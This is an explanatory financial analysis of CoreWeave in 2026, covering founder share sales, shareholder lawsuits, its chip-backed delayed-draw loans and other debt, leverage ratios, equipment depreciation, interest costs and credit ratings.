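"Fully disclosed" is mostly right, and investors should probably have paid more attention to the disclosures. CoreWeave published the November plans on 2 March and McBee's newer plan in early May. By then anyone could have calculated that the founders could sell up to 26.4 million shares, worth about $2.6 billion at $100 each. Bloomberg's October total of $2.4 billion for 2026 was therefore less of a surprise than the reaction to it suggested. But outsiders didn't learn of the November plans for more than three months,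 and the price limits stayed secret.

The sales were "entirely standard" in their use of pre-arranged plans, which CoreWeave's policy strongly recommends for officers and directors, but the amounts were not ordinary. Nejat Seyhun, a University of Michigan professor who studies insider trading, told reporters that sales worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars would of course attract attention, according to 杨. But he questioned whether they were unusual, since they reflected how many shares the founders had to begin with.

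Lapshin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave founders sold $2.3 billion worth of stock with their IPO* that a company spokesman also attributed the sales to the founders' need to manage their personal liquidity and diversify their assets. This is plausible because nearly all of a founder's wealth may be in one volatile stock, and CoreWeave's policy bans the usual alternatives to selling, such as short sales and hedges that would pay out if the shares fell. Pledging shares as security for a loan requires special approval. A founder who wants less exposure to CoreWeave therefore has few options besides selling shares or giving them away.

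Paul Meeks, an analyst at Freedom Capital Markets, called the sales "obviously a bad signal in terms of market perception" and said he had raised the matter with CoreWeave's executives several times. He objected to how the sales looked, but thought other people were exaggerating their importance. He kept his price target at $151 when the shares were at $98.50. By mid-November they had fallen to about $53.

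A founder may sell shares both to diversify and because he privately doubts the company, and the plan disclosures don't show how much each motive mattered. McBee has sold a much larger fraction of his shares than Intrator. A general need to diversify would apply to both men, so it can't explain the gap. The gap could suggest that McBee has more doubts, but he may also need more cash or be less willing to take risk.

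### Shareholder lawsuits

CoreWeave's quarterly report for early 2026 mentions a proposed class action, filed in January against the company and certain executives, and a consolidated derivative action, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. The claims are allegations. The report's warning to investors about such suits links them to volatile share prices and doesn't mention the founders' sales.

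Investors suing for securities fraud often cite insider sales as evidence of intent. They must show that executives misled them deliberately or recklessly. A 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, requires their complaint to contain facts that create a "strong inference" of that state of mind. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Large, unusually timed sales can help plaintiffs by suggesting that executives had a motive to keep the share price up.

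Courts usually give less weight to sales under a plan, because the executive set the terms earlier. It therefore matters when the executive adopted the plan. In a 2015 case about Green Mountain Coffee, the federal appeals court in New York held that a plan does not protect executives if they adopted it during the period of the alleged fraud and the complaint adequately alleges that they did so to profit from an inflated stock price.

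The January complaint can't have relied on the November plans when it was filed, because CoreWeave hadn't yet disclosed them and the founders hadn't started selling under them. It could have relied only on the $0.9 billion of stock that they sold in 2025 and perhaps a little from early January. But plaintiffs can amend their complaints, and the Green Mountain exception could matter because CoreWeave has been public for such a short time. Its shares had traded for only eight weeks when Venturo and Intrator adopted their May 2025 plans. If plaintiffs alleged that CoreWeave had misled investors from the listing onward, every founder's plan with a known adoption date could fall within the period of the alleged fraud.

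## How CoreWeave borrows to buy chips

To pay for its chips, CoreWeave borrows through subsidiaries and through the parent company, CoreWeave, Inc. The subsidiaries, each of which holds particular customer contracts, take out delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs). They draw these loans in stages and use the chips and contracts as collateral. The parent sells bonds, borrows from banks and buys equipment on credit.

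The DDTLs make up less than half of CoreWeave's debt, though they get most of the attention. CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). About $17.6 billion of that was in the DDTLs, based on loan balances that the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) took from CoreWeave's filings for *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*. The parent's senior unsecured notes and convertible notes totaled roughly $21 billion. It also owed suppliers $6.9 billion and had drawn $1.2 billion from a bank credit line.

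### One loan from start to finish

CoreWeave first signs a customer to a take-or-pay contract, which requires the customer to pay for reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. CoreWeave then sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and the chips that will serve it. Lenders call the subsidiary a special-purpose vehicle because it has no other business and few other creditors. The borrower for DDTL 4.0, an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, is CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, according to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

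The subsidiary draws the money as equipment arrives. Under DDTL 4.0 it can draw until the end of June 2027, and it pays a fee of 0.5% a year on the undrawn amount. The parent buys the chips and sells them to the subsidiary, which pays with the loan. The lenders fund 60% to 90% of the equipment's cost, depending on the loan, and the parent has to provide the rest.

In return, the subsidiary pledges nearly all its assets to the lenders, and the holding company that owns it pledges its shares in the subsidiary. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take it over with both its chips and its contract. This is worth much more to them than the right to seize and auction used servers.

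Once the chips are running, the customer's payments go into the subsidiary's own account. The subsidiary uses that money to cover operating costs such as power, then pays interest and principal. It must also keep a cash reserve, which under DDTL 4.0 covers about three months of loan payments and operating costs. The parent gets whatever is left, as long as the subsidiary is meeting the loan's conditions.

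### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a customer agrees to pay $36 million a year for five years, and that the chips and other equipment cost $100 million. Lenders advance $80 million at 8% interest, in two draws of $40 million as the servers arrive, and the parent puts in $20 million. Running costs are $8 million a year. The subsidiary repays the loan in five equal yearly payments of about $20 million, starting once everything is in service. (The real loans have monthly or quarterly payments.)

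| Year | Owed at start | Interest | Principal repaid | Owed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80.0 million | $6.4 million | $13.6 million | $66.4 million |
| 2 | $66.4 million | $5.3 million | $14.7 million | $51.6 million |
| 3 | $51.6 million | $4.1 million | $15.9 million | $35.7 million |
| 4 | $35.7 million | $2.9 million | $17.2 million | $18.6 million |
| 5 | $18.6 million | $1.5 million | $18.6 million | $0 |

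After running costs, the subsidiary has $28 million a year to cover $20 million in payments, or 1.4 times what it needs. Two of CoreWeave's older loans, DDTL 2.0 and DDTL 2.1, use the same ratio. Cape Fear Advisors found that the borrowers must repay enough principal to keep projected contract cash at 1.40 times the remaining loan payments.

The parent puts in $20 million and receives $8 million a year, or $40 million over five years. It also ends up with five-year-old chips and no loan against them. That's a good return if everything goes to plan, though the parent has to pay its head-office costs and its own interest out of the $40 million.

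If the customer's payments fell by 22%, from $36 million to $28 million, the subsidiary's lenders would still receive their full payments on time, but the parent would get nothing. The parent's lenders depend heavily on that $8 million difference, so their loans can be at risk even when the subsidiary's lenders are safe.

### The main debts compared

Most of the DDTLs charge a margin over the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. Judging by the pricing of CoreWeave's loans, SOFR was around 3.5% to 4% in 2026.

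| Debt | Size | Interest | Due | Security | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 3.0 (July 2025) | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 4% | August 2030 | Chips, OpenAI contract | – |
| DDTL 4.0 (March 2026) | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25%, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 | Chips, Meta contracts | A3 / A (low) |
| Senior unsecured notes (April 2026) | $2.75 billion | 9.75% | 2031 | None | Below investment grade |
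| DDTL 5.0 (spring 2026) | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.5% | November 2031 | Chips, two customers' contracts | Ba2 / BB+ |
| DDTL 5.5 (August 2026) | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.5% | September 2031 | Chips, shorter contracts | Ba2 / BB+ |
| Convertible notes (September 2026) | $4.2 billion | 2.875% | 2033 | None | – |
| New Meta-backed loan (December 2026) | $4.35 billion | Benchmark + 3% | Six-year term | Chips for a Meta contract | Investment grade |

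DDTL 3.0 paid for equipment to serve OpenAI. CoreWeave's next big loan, DDTL 4.0, was backed by contracts with Meta, a much more certain payer. It was the first loan of its kind to get an investment-grade rating, meaning that the rating agencies considered default unlikely. According to CoreWeave, Moody's rated it A3, three steps above the lowest investment grade, and DBRS gave it the equivalent A (low). Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the contracts were worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the $8.5 billion CoreWeave could borrow.

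CoreWeave could borrow $7.5 billion under DDTL 4.0 at first, and the other $1 billion as the equipment reached steady operation. It had borrowed $4.6 billion by the end of September. The interest rate was about 6%, but CoreWeave also paid $142 million to arrange the loan, which helped raise the effective rate in its accounts to 7%.

DDTL 5.0 followed within a few months and cost much more. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*, its margin over SOFR is twice DDTL 4.0's because it pays for equipment to serve two large customers that lack investment-grade ratings. Moody's rated it Ba2, five steps below DDTL 4.0. It was the first DDTL that CoreWeave's banks sold widely to investors who could then trade it. Demand was strong enough for CoreWeave to cut the margin by half a percentage point during the sale.

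CoreWeave got the cheaper rate again when it went back to borrowing on the strength of Meta's credit. In early December 2026 it completed a six-year loan secured by chips for a Meta contract, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Lenders paid 98.75 cents for each dollar of debt, which raises the total cost to around 7% a year. They placed orders for more than $10 billion. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) put the orders at more than $8 billion. Either figure is about twice what CoreWeave was offering.

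CoreWeave's three oldest DDTLs still had $6.4 billion outstanding at the end of September. Their effective rates in March were 15%, 11% and 9%, and the riskiest part of DDTL 2.0 has a margin of 13 percentage points over SOFR. Even DDTL 5.0 is cheap compared with those. In CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, Intrator told shareholders that the company had cut its average cost of debt by more than three percentage points in a year, saving roughly $700 million annually.

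CoreWeave is also paying down its old loans quickly. It repaid $2.2 billion of DDTL 2.0 in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of what it owed on that loan at the start of the year.

### A loan that outlasts its contracts

Before DDTL 5.5, the customer contracts behind CoreWeave's contract-backed loans ran until the loans were due, according to *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), an announcement by CoreWeave's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. DDTL 5.5 lasts about five years, but its contracts average only about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). So CoreWeave will have to find roughly two more years of revenue from the chips the loan pays for.

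The customers reportedly include the AI developer Anthropic and the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*, 2026). Jane Street also owns CoreWeave shares. When their contracts end, CoreWeave can renew them or rent the chips to someone else, subject to conditions in the loan agreement. CoreWeave defends the arrangement by arguing that many companies prefer shorter contracts and will pay more for them. That's probably true, but the higher price has to compensate for the risk that nobody will rent three-year-old chips at close to the original price.

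In the invented example, the subsidiary still owes $35.7 million, or 45% of the original loan, after three years. If DDTL 5.5 followed the same pattern, about $1.2 billion would be outstanding when the average contract ended. CoreWeave hasn't published the loan's repayment schedule, so the real number could be quite different.

Suppose the subsidiary in the example can then rent out its chips for only half the old price, $18 million a year. After $8 million of running costs, it has $10 million left toward a $20 million debt payment. The parent guarantees DDTL 5.5, so the lenders can turn to it for the missing $10 million, which it would have to pay from its other money.

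The lenders also have a larger cushion than those behind DDTL 4.0, because CoreWeave has to put in more of its own money upfront. The lenders fund at most 70% of capital spending on any date when CoreWeave draws money, according to Cape Fear Advisors, compared with up to 90% of equipment costs under DDTL 4.0.

Moody's rated DDTL 5.5 Ba2, two steps below investment grade, and Fitch rated it BB+, one step below. Both ratings were the same as for DDTL 5.0. CoreWeave said they reflected the loan's collateral and structural protections. Lenders charged a percentage point more than on DDTL 5.0, so they seem to have been more worried about the new loan than the agencies were.

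It's hard to say how much of that extra point compensates lenders for the gap between the contracts and the loan, because the customers are different and lenders may have become warier of AI debt in general between the spring and August. But the gap is an obvious new risk, so lenders probably charged something for it.

### What the parent borrows

The parent's senior unsecured notes are ordinary corporate bonds. In April 2026 CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of 9.75% notes in two batches, after increasing the first by $500 million, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026). It also has $1.25 billion of 9.625% notes and $3.75 billion of notes from 2025 with effective rates of about 10%. In the second quarter it sold its first Eurobond, a bond for investors outside its home market.

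CoreWeave said the April notes were for "general corporate purposes", so no particular contract backs them. That doesn't quite fit Intrator's letter to shareholders, in which he wrote that the founders' instinct was to "never outrun our contracts". His description fits the DDTLs well. But CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and only about $8 billion of that was in the subsidiaries that hold the contracts.

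The parent may well have spent much of the other $17.9 billion on equipment for signed customers, because it has to pay its share of each deal's chips and often needs equipment before a subsidiary can draw a loan. But the noteholders have no direct claim on those customers' payments.

Convertible notes pay less interest because their holders can exchange them for shares if the price rises enough. The September notes cost CoreWeave more than their 2.875% interest rate, which makes them look like its cheapest recent debt. CoreWeave received $4.137 billion after fees and spent $566 million of it on capped calls, according to Equibles. These are options that gain value if the shares rise, offsetting some of the dilution when noteholders convert.

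That left CoreWeave about $3.57 billion to spend, and it must repay $4.2 billion in 2033 if nobody converts. If we count the options as a borrowing cost and assume they expire worthless, CoreWeave is paying about 5.5% a year. If the shares recover strongly, it pays less in cash and existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

The price of this kind of borrowing has gone up too. In April CoreWeave had sold $4 billion of convertible notes at 1.75%.

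Suppliers are another large source of credit. In what CoreWeave calls OEM (original equipment manufacturer) financing, a server maker or its finance partner lets CoreWeave take equipment and pay for it over several years. The effective rate was about 10% in March, much closer to the cost of unsecured notes than to that of DDTL 4.0. Supplier debt with a claim on the parent grew from $4.2 billion to $6.9 billion in the third quarter.

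The bank credit line is cheaper, at about 6% in March, but small. CoreWeave can use up to $2.5 billion, including guarantees to landlords, with certain assets as collateral. CoreWeave also owes about $280 million, at an effective rate of 12%, to Magnetar, the investment firm that sold more stock than the founders.

### Leases

CoreWeave rents many of the buildings where its chips run. At the end of March 2026 it had $10.1 billion of operating lease liabilities, the present value of rent it has committed to pay. Accountants list these separately from debt, so the $46.9 billion does not include them. CoreWeave must keep paying the rent whether or not it has customers for the buildings.

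CoreWeave's leases can also last much longer than its customer contracts, which averaged about five years at the end of 2025. CoreWeave describes one arrangement in which it leases data-center equipment from a provider for 14 years at an implied interest rate of 13%. It has also lent that provider about $300 million at the same rate.

### Why one loan cost 6% and the notes yielded over 15%

Part of the difference is timing. CoreWeave agreed to pay about 6% on DDTL 4.0 in March, while its 9.75% notes yielded nearly 16% in October, according to Burns (2026) in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*. When CoreWeave first sold those notes in April, the gap was less than four percentage points. The gap had widened by November, when CoreWeave was discussing a contract-backed loan at 7% to 7.5%, about half what its unsecured notes yielded, according to Dina.

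The customer's credit strongly affects what lenders charge. DDTL 4.0 and DDTL 5.0 came only months apart, and both have chips as collateral. CoreWeave, the parent company, guarantees only DDTL 5.0, yet lenders charged twice the margin on it. They evidently preferred Meta's promise to pay, which backs DDTL 4.0, without CoreWeave's guarantee to a weaker customer's promise with it.

The chips that secure a DDTL lose value quickly, but CoreWeave pays down the loan over the same period, which also protects the lenders. In the invented example, the lenders have recovered more than half of their money after three years. A noteholder receives only interest until 2031, when the whole principal comes due and the chips that CoreWeave bought in 2026 will be about five years old. CoreWeave will probably have to borrow again to repay many of its notes, so noteholders depend on future lenders' willingness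 to lend as well as on the business.

The subsidiaries' lenders have a claim on the chips and contracts ahead of noteholders, and a modest fall in customers' payments could eliminate the surplus that reaches the parent. When investors start to doubt CoreWeave, the notes should therefore fall much more in price than the DDTLs.

CoreWeave's interest rate also matters to shareholders. In *Tens of billions in days*, Estrada (2026) quotes Morningstar analyst Luke Yang as saying that an increase of one or two percentage points in the company's overall interest burden "can completely break the business model". One point on $46.9 billion is about $470 million a year, so his worry is reasonable. But higher rates would take time to do damage, mainly through new loans, because the notes have fixed rates and CoreWeave must hedge at least 95% of DDTL 4.0's expected floating-rate borrowing once the drawing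 period ends.

### How trouble could spread

Each deal's money is kept in a separate subsidiary, but the parent's guarantees still link the deals. The parent guarantees every DDTL except DDTL 4.0 and one of the two borrowers under DDTL 3.0, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The guaranteed loans total $10.7 billion, not counting any of DDTL 3.0. Their lenders are repaid first from the deal's own cash and then, if that falls short, by the parent.

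A guarantee can hurt noteholders even if they had no part in the failed deal. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the parent fails owing noteholders $50 million and has $30 million of assets that nobody else has a claim on. The noteholders get back 60 cents on the dollar. If a subsidiary's lenders also claim $25 million under a guarantee, and rank equally with the noteholders, both groups get 40 cents.

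DDTL 4.0 exposes the parent company to less risk. It is non-recourse, so if Meta's contracts failed, the lenders could take the subsidiary and its chips but generally couldn't make the parent cover a shortfall. The limited exceptions in loans like this usually cover things like fraud. The parent would still lose its investment and the surplus it expected.

Loan covenants, the conditions a borrower must meet, can also stop cash from reaching the parent. The DDTL 4.0 subsidiary faces limits on taking on more debt, selling assets and paying dividends. The DDTL 3.0 agreement has a cash trap that names OpenAI, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A cash trap generally keeps surplus money inside the subsidiary after a specified warning sign. This protects the subsidiary's lenders, but the parent loses income when it may need it most.

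The lenders added a less obvious clause of this sort to DDTL 2.1 in September 2025. If CoreWeave lets certain customers change their contracts, the repayments on that part of the loan can't fall below the amounts implied by the original contracts unless the lenders agree. A customer who negotiates a discount or a shorter contract could therefore leave the subsidiary with less income but the same loan payments, and the parent would probably have to make up the difference.

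Many companies' debts also have cross-default clauses, under which a default on one debt lets other lenders demand early repayment of theirs. The debt note in CoreWeave's quarterly report for early 2026 doesn't describe any. Bonds from companies with junk ratings nearly always have some version of the clause, so CoreWeave's probably do too, but the clauses may exclude non-recourse subsidiaries, in which case a default on DDTL 4.0 wouldn't trigger them. If the parent had guaranteed a loan, it could still default by failing to pay when the lenders called on the guarantee.

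Financial trouble at the parent can also hurt the subsidiaries. Cape Fear Advisors points out that customers' obligation to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing power. The subsidiaries own the chips, but they need CoreWeave's staff, software and data centers to run them. Lenders whose loan is rated A3 therefore still rely on CoreWeave, because even Meta might have grounds to withhold payment if the parent ran out of money and service suffered.

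## What 6.3 times gross leverage measures

On 17 October 2026, a Motley Fool article gave a projection that CoreWeave's gross leverage would be 6.3 times at the end of the year. Gross leverage is a company's total debt, before subtracting cash, divided by a year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). EBITDA is roughly what a business earns before it pays for interest, taxes and equipment. At 6.3 times, a company would need 6.3 years to repay its debt if its EBITDA stayed the same and it spent none of it on interest, tax or new chips.

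The article repeated the figure from another source, and it's not clear who made the projection or which debt and EBITDA they used. That matters because analysts calculate the ratio in several ways, and the results range from about 5 to more than 8 using CoreWeave's own figures.

### The ratio on CoreWeave's figures

CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The debt on the balance sheet that CoreWeave (2026) published in August totals slightly less, $35.1 billion, presumably because accountants deduct borrowing fees and discounts that the company hasn't yet charged against profit. The same release gives adjusted EBITDA of $1.51 billion for the second quarter. Four quarters at that pace would be $6.04 billion, and $35.6 billion is 5.9 times that.

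At the end of September, the debt was $46.9 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion and operating income was $207 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Adjusted EBITDA was about $2.15 billion if it was the same share of revenue as in the second quarter, or about $2.35 billion if depreciation was the same share instead. The table uses the midpoint, $2.25 billion.

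| Version | Debt | Yearly EBITDA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, latest quarter times four | $35.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 5.9 |
| September, latest quarter times four | $46.9 billion | about $9.0 billion (estimate) | about 5.2 |
| June, previous twelve months | $35.6 billion | about $4.4 billion (estimate) | about 8.1 |
| September, previous twelve months | $46.9 billion | about $5.8 billion (estimate) | about 8.1 |
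| June, latest quarter times four, net of cash | $30.1 billion | $6.0 billion | 5.0 |
| June, latest quarter times four, with leases | $52.1 billion | $6.0 billion | 8.6 |

The twelve months to June include the third quarter of 2025, when adjusted EBITDA was only $838 million, according to Business Wire (2025). Both twelve-month versions also include an estimate of about $0.9 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, based on that quarter's revenue. CoreWeave was much smaller then, so these versions compare its 2026 debt partly with 2025 earnings. Multiplying the latest quarter by four avoids this problem but assumes that the quarter was typical and that customers will keep paying at the same rate for a year.

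Deducting cash from debt makes less sense for CoreWeave than for most companies. It had $5.5 billion of unrestricted cash in June, but it had spent $6.4 billion on property and equipment in the previous three months. The cash was meant to pay for chips, and using it to repay lenders would probably have halted construction.

Leases change the ratio the most. CoreWeave's lease liabilities were $16.5 billion in June, about twice as much as six months earlier. The 8.6 in the table is too high because it counts leases both as debt and as rent already deducted from adjusted EBITDA. Adding back the $198 million of non-cash lease expense in CoreWeave's cash-flow statement lowers the ratio to 7.6. The full rent was presumably larger, so a fair figure would be lower still.

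### What the 6.3 projection probably assumes

In November, CoreWeave forecast 2026 revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion, which leaves $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion for the fourth quarter. Meeks, the Freedom Capital Markets analyst, thought the adjusted EBITDA margin could approach 69% by the end of the year, according to Webull. At a margin between 60% and 69%, adjusted EBITDA would be around $3.1 billion for the fourth quarter and around $8 billion for 2026.

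A ratio of 6.3 would then require about $50 billion of debt at the end of December. That is very plausible, since CoreWeave was only about $3 billion short of it in September and was still borrowing. If the forecaster had multiplied fourth-quarter EBITDA by four, the same ratio would require about $78 billion of debt. CoreWeave would have to borrow $31 billion in one quarter, after adding $11 billion in the third. So the 6.3 is almost certainly year-end debt divided by EBITDA for the whole of 2026. (A forecaster in October didn't have the November guidance and may have used somewhat lower figures for both.)

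On that reading, 6.3 times would be an improvement on the comparable ratio for September, about 8.1, because a much stronger quarter would replace the last quarter of 2025 in the calculation. With that stronger quarter multiplied by four, $50 billion of debt would give a ratio of only about 4. Comparing the projected 6.3 with the 5.9 for June would wrongly suggest that leverage was rising.

The projection also depends on how much CoreWeave borrows in the last weeks of the year, since each extra $5 billion of debt adds about 0.6 to the ratio. In August, Morgan Stanley expected debt of about $38 billion at the end of 2026, according to Zhitong Finance's *The more you earn, the worse you lose!* (2026). CoreWeave had already passed that by almost $9 billion before the end of September.

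### Why fast growth raises the ratio

CoreWeave has to buy and install chips before a customer pays to use them, so its debt rises before its EBITDA does. *CoreWeave, Twenty-Seven Years* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company had spent $40.9 billion on property and equipment by the end of March 2026, of which $9.6 billion was still under construction and earning nothing. Gross leverage was then about 5.4, based on the first quarter's adjusted EBITDA multiplied by four. If the unfinished equipment had been earning at the same rate as the rest, the ratio would have been about 4.2.

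The invented deal in which a subsidiary borrows $80 million and earns $28 million a year after running costs shows how this can go on for years. Suppose a company has had one such deal running for a year and has just borrowed for a second. It owes $66.4 million on the first loan and $80 million on the second. Only the first deal is earning, so the company's leverage is 5.2.

A year later both deals are earning. If the company has stopped growing, it owes $118 million and has EBITDA of $56 million, so the ratio is 2.1. If it has doubled again by borrowing for two more deals, it owes $278 million with the same EBITDA, and the ratio is 5.0. The ratio could stay near 5 for as long as the company kept doubling, even if every customer paid on time.

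So high leverage at a fast-growing company doesn't prove that its deals lose money, but it does mean the company has borrowed a lot against revenue that hasn't started. If a data center is late or a customer backs out, the debt remains. The example also leaves out the parent's own notes, which don't shrink each year as the subsidiary's loan does.

The ratio also depends on how much customers pay in advance, because those payments help fund construction but generally don't count as debt. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion of customer advances in the third quarter (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). Intrator expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits within three months of the November results. Borrowing that $9 billion instead would add about 1.1 to the year-end ratio.

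CoreWeave does owe computing power in return for this money. In June it had $9.7 billion of deferred revenue on its balance sheet, for service that customers had paid or been billed for but not yet received. A prepayment can closely resemble a loan. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave had reclassified a $230 million customer deposit as debt after the contract gained a termination right.

### What adjusted EBITDA leaves out

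CoreWeave lost $626 million in the second quarter but reported adjusted EBITDA of $1.51 billion. Its results release lists the adjustments that account for the difference.

| Second quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net loss | –$626 million |
| Add depreciation and amortization | $1,393 million |
| Add net interest | $640 million |
| Add stock pay | $165 million |
| Add income tax | $62 million |
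| Add acquisition costs | $1 million |
| Subtract other income | –$125 million |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $1,510 million |

Stock pay doesn't use cash, but it gives employees part of the company, which reduces existing shareholders' stake. Treating it as an ordinary expense would raise June's leverage from 5.9 to 6.6 times.

Depreciation is far more important. When CoreWeave buys a server, it spreads the expense over the years it expects to use the machine, and each year's portion is depreciation. Analysts leave it out of EBITDA because the company has already spent the cash, and lenders care about the cash coming in now.

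That reasoning works best for assets that last much longer than the debt, such as a pipeline. CoreWeave's chips wear out or fall behind newer ones by about the time its loans come due, so it must keep buying replacements to stay the same size. Most of its chips are new, so it hasn't yet had to replace many. A fast-growing chip owner therefore looks better on EBITDA than it would in a steady state, which partly offsets how growth inflates its debt.

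Adjusted operating income, which subtracts depreciation but not interest or stock pay, was only $128 million in the second quarter. Debt in June was about 70 times that amount annualized. That ratio overstates the problem because it still includes debt on unfinished data centers, but it shows how much the 5.9 figure depends on leaving out the cost of the chips.

### How long the chips last

CoreWeave assumes that its computing equipment lasts six years, up from five before January 2023. It attributed the change to advances in "hardware performance, software optimization, and data center design", in an explanation quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. In its annual report for 2025, the company also credits its Mission Control software with extending the equipment's useful life. Fortune reported that when investors raised the matter in August, executives pointed to inference, the everyday running of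 finished AI models. Inference can often run on chips that are no longer good enough to train the newest models.

However, CoreWeave says in its risk disclosures that it replaces older components with the latest technology as part of maintaining its infrastructure. Its customer contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025, so in a chip's sixth year CoreWeave would often have to find a new customer for it at the going rate for old chips.

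At the end of March 2026, the equipment that CoreWeave depreciates over six years had cost $26.6 billion. The table shows what the company's first-quarter results would have looked like with shorter depreciation periods. The calculation simply divides the cost evenly over the assumed number of years.

| Assumed life | Depreciation per quarter | Operating loss, first quarter | Adjusted EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
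| Six years (CoreWeave's) | $1.11 billion | $0.14 billion | $1.16 billion |
| Five years | $1.33 billion | $0.37 billion | $1.16 billion |
| Four years | $1.66 billion | $0.70 billion | $1.16 billion |
| Three years | $2.22 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.16 billion |

Gross leverage, in the last column, would be 5.4 whether the chips lasted three years or six, though the difference would matter greatly to a lender. If CoreWeave shortened its estimate, profit would initially fall by more than the table shows, because the company would have to spread the chips' remaining cost over fewer years.

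Depreciating the equipment CoreWeave had in March over five years instead of six would add $222 million of expense a quarter, enough to have turned the third quarter's $207 million operating profit into a loss. CoreWeave has added a great deal of equipment since.

Cape Fear Advisors goes much further and argues that the equipment would have to run for 27 years to cover its cost and the interest on the debt that bought it. It calculates that first-quarter EBITDA, annualized and without adding back stock pay, was 12.8% of the cost of the equipment in service. CoreWeave was paying about 9.1% a year on its debt, which left 3.7% to recover the original cost, and 100 divided by 3.7 is 27. To cover the interest and recover the cost in six years, the equipment would have to earn almost 26% of its cost a year.

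The 27-year figure is too pessimistic because the method charges interest on the full purchase price until the end, as if CoreWeave repaid nothing along the way. CoreWeave gradually repays the principal on its contract-backed loans, although the article justifies the method by saying that none of its lenders are repaid this way. With gradual repayment, the method's answer drops to about 14 years, or about nine on the most generous assumptions, and both are still longer than six years.

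The first quarter was also a poor one to extrapolate from, because CoreWeave had an operating loss then but an operating profit in the third quarter. Operating profit is what remains after depreciation, so at the third quarter's pace the equipment would earn back slightly more than its cost over a six-year life, but not nearly enough to pay the interest too.

### Interest and losses

CoreWeave's interest bill roughly doubles between the first and last quarters of 2026, if its forecast is right. Revenue grows slightly faster.

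| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.08 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion | $4.7–5.0 billion |
| Operating income | –$144 million | –$49 million | $207 million | – |
| Net interest | $536 million | $640 million | $846 million | $1.05–1.15 billion |
| Interest as part of revenue | 26% | 25% | 23% | 21–25% |
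| Net loss | $740 million | $626 million | $709 million | – |

In the third quarter, operating income covered about a quarter of the interest. The remaining $639 million of interest accounted for 90% of the $709 million net loss, and tax and other items made up the rest. A year earlier, the quarterly loss was $110 million, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

Whether CoreWeave's losses are getting worse relative to sales depends on the measure. Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026) reported in August that CoreWeave was losing more for every dollar of sales. That's true of its adjusted net loss, which rose from 11% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 22% a year later. Under standard accounting rules, the net loss was 24% of revenue in both quarters. It then fell to 19% in the third quarter of 2026, still much higher than the 8%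 of a year earlier.

CoreWeave would need an operating margin of around 23% in the fourth quarter to cover its interest bill. Meeks, one of the optimists, expected an adjusted margin of 15%. On the company's revenue guidance, that would be about $730 million, nearly $400 million less than the interest, before deducting stock pay or tax. So CoreWeave will very likely report another large loss for the fourth quarter even if business goes well.

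The reported interest also excludes some of the interest on money spent building data centers. Accounting rules let a company add this interest to the cost of the asset during construction, and CoreWeave did so with $97 million in the first quarter. That interest reaches the income statement later as depreciation, which adjusted EBITDA also excludes.

Whether a company can afford its debt depends on its interest rate as well as its leverage. Multiplying the leverage ratio by the average interest rate gives the share of EBITDA that goes to interest. At 9%, roughly what CoreWeave pays, a company with leverage of 6.3 spends 57% of its EBITDA on interest. At 5% it would spend 32%. CoreWeave's actual share at the end of 2026 should be closer to 35%, because its EBITDA is growing so quickly that the fourth-quarter figure will be well above the year's quarterly average. EBITDA would then cover the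 interest nearly three times over, but the company also has to repay principal and buy chips.

### The company's credit ratings

In August 2026, S&P rated CoreWeave B+, Moody's rated it Ba3 and Fitch rated it BB−, according to Zhitong Finance. S&P's rating is four steps below investment grade, and the other two are three steps below. These ratings cover the whole company, so they can be far lower than the A3 that Moody's gave a loan backed by Meta's contracts. 金融界 still described CoreWeave as junk-rated on 4 December, so it had not been upgraded to investment grade by then, though its ratings may have changed by less.

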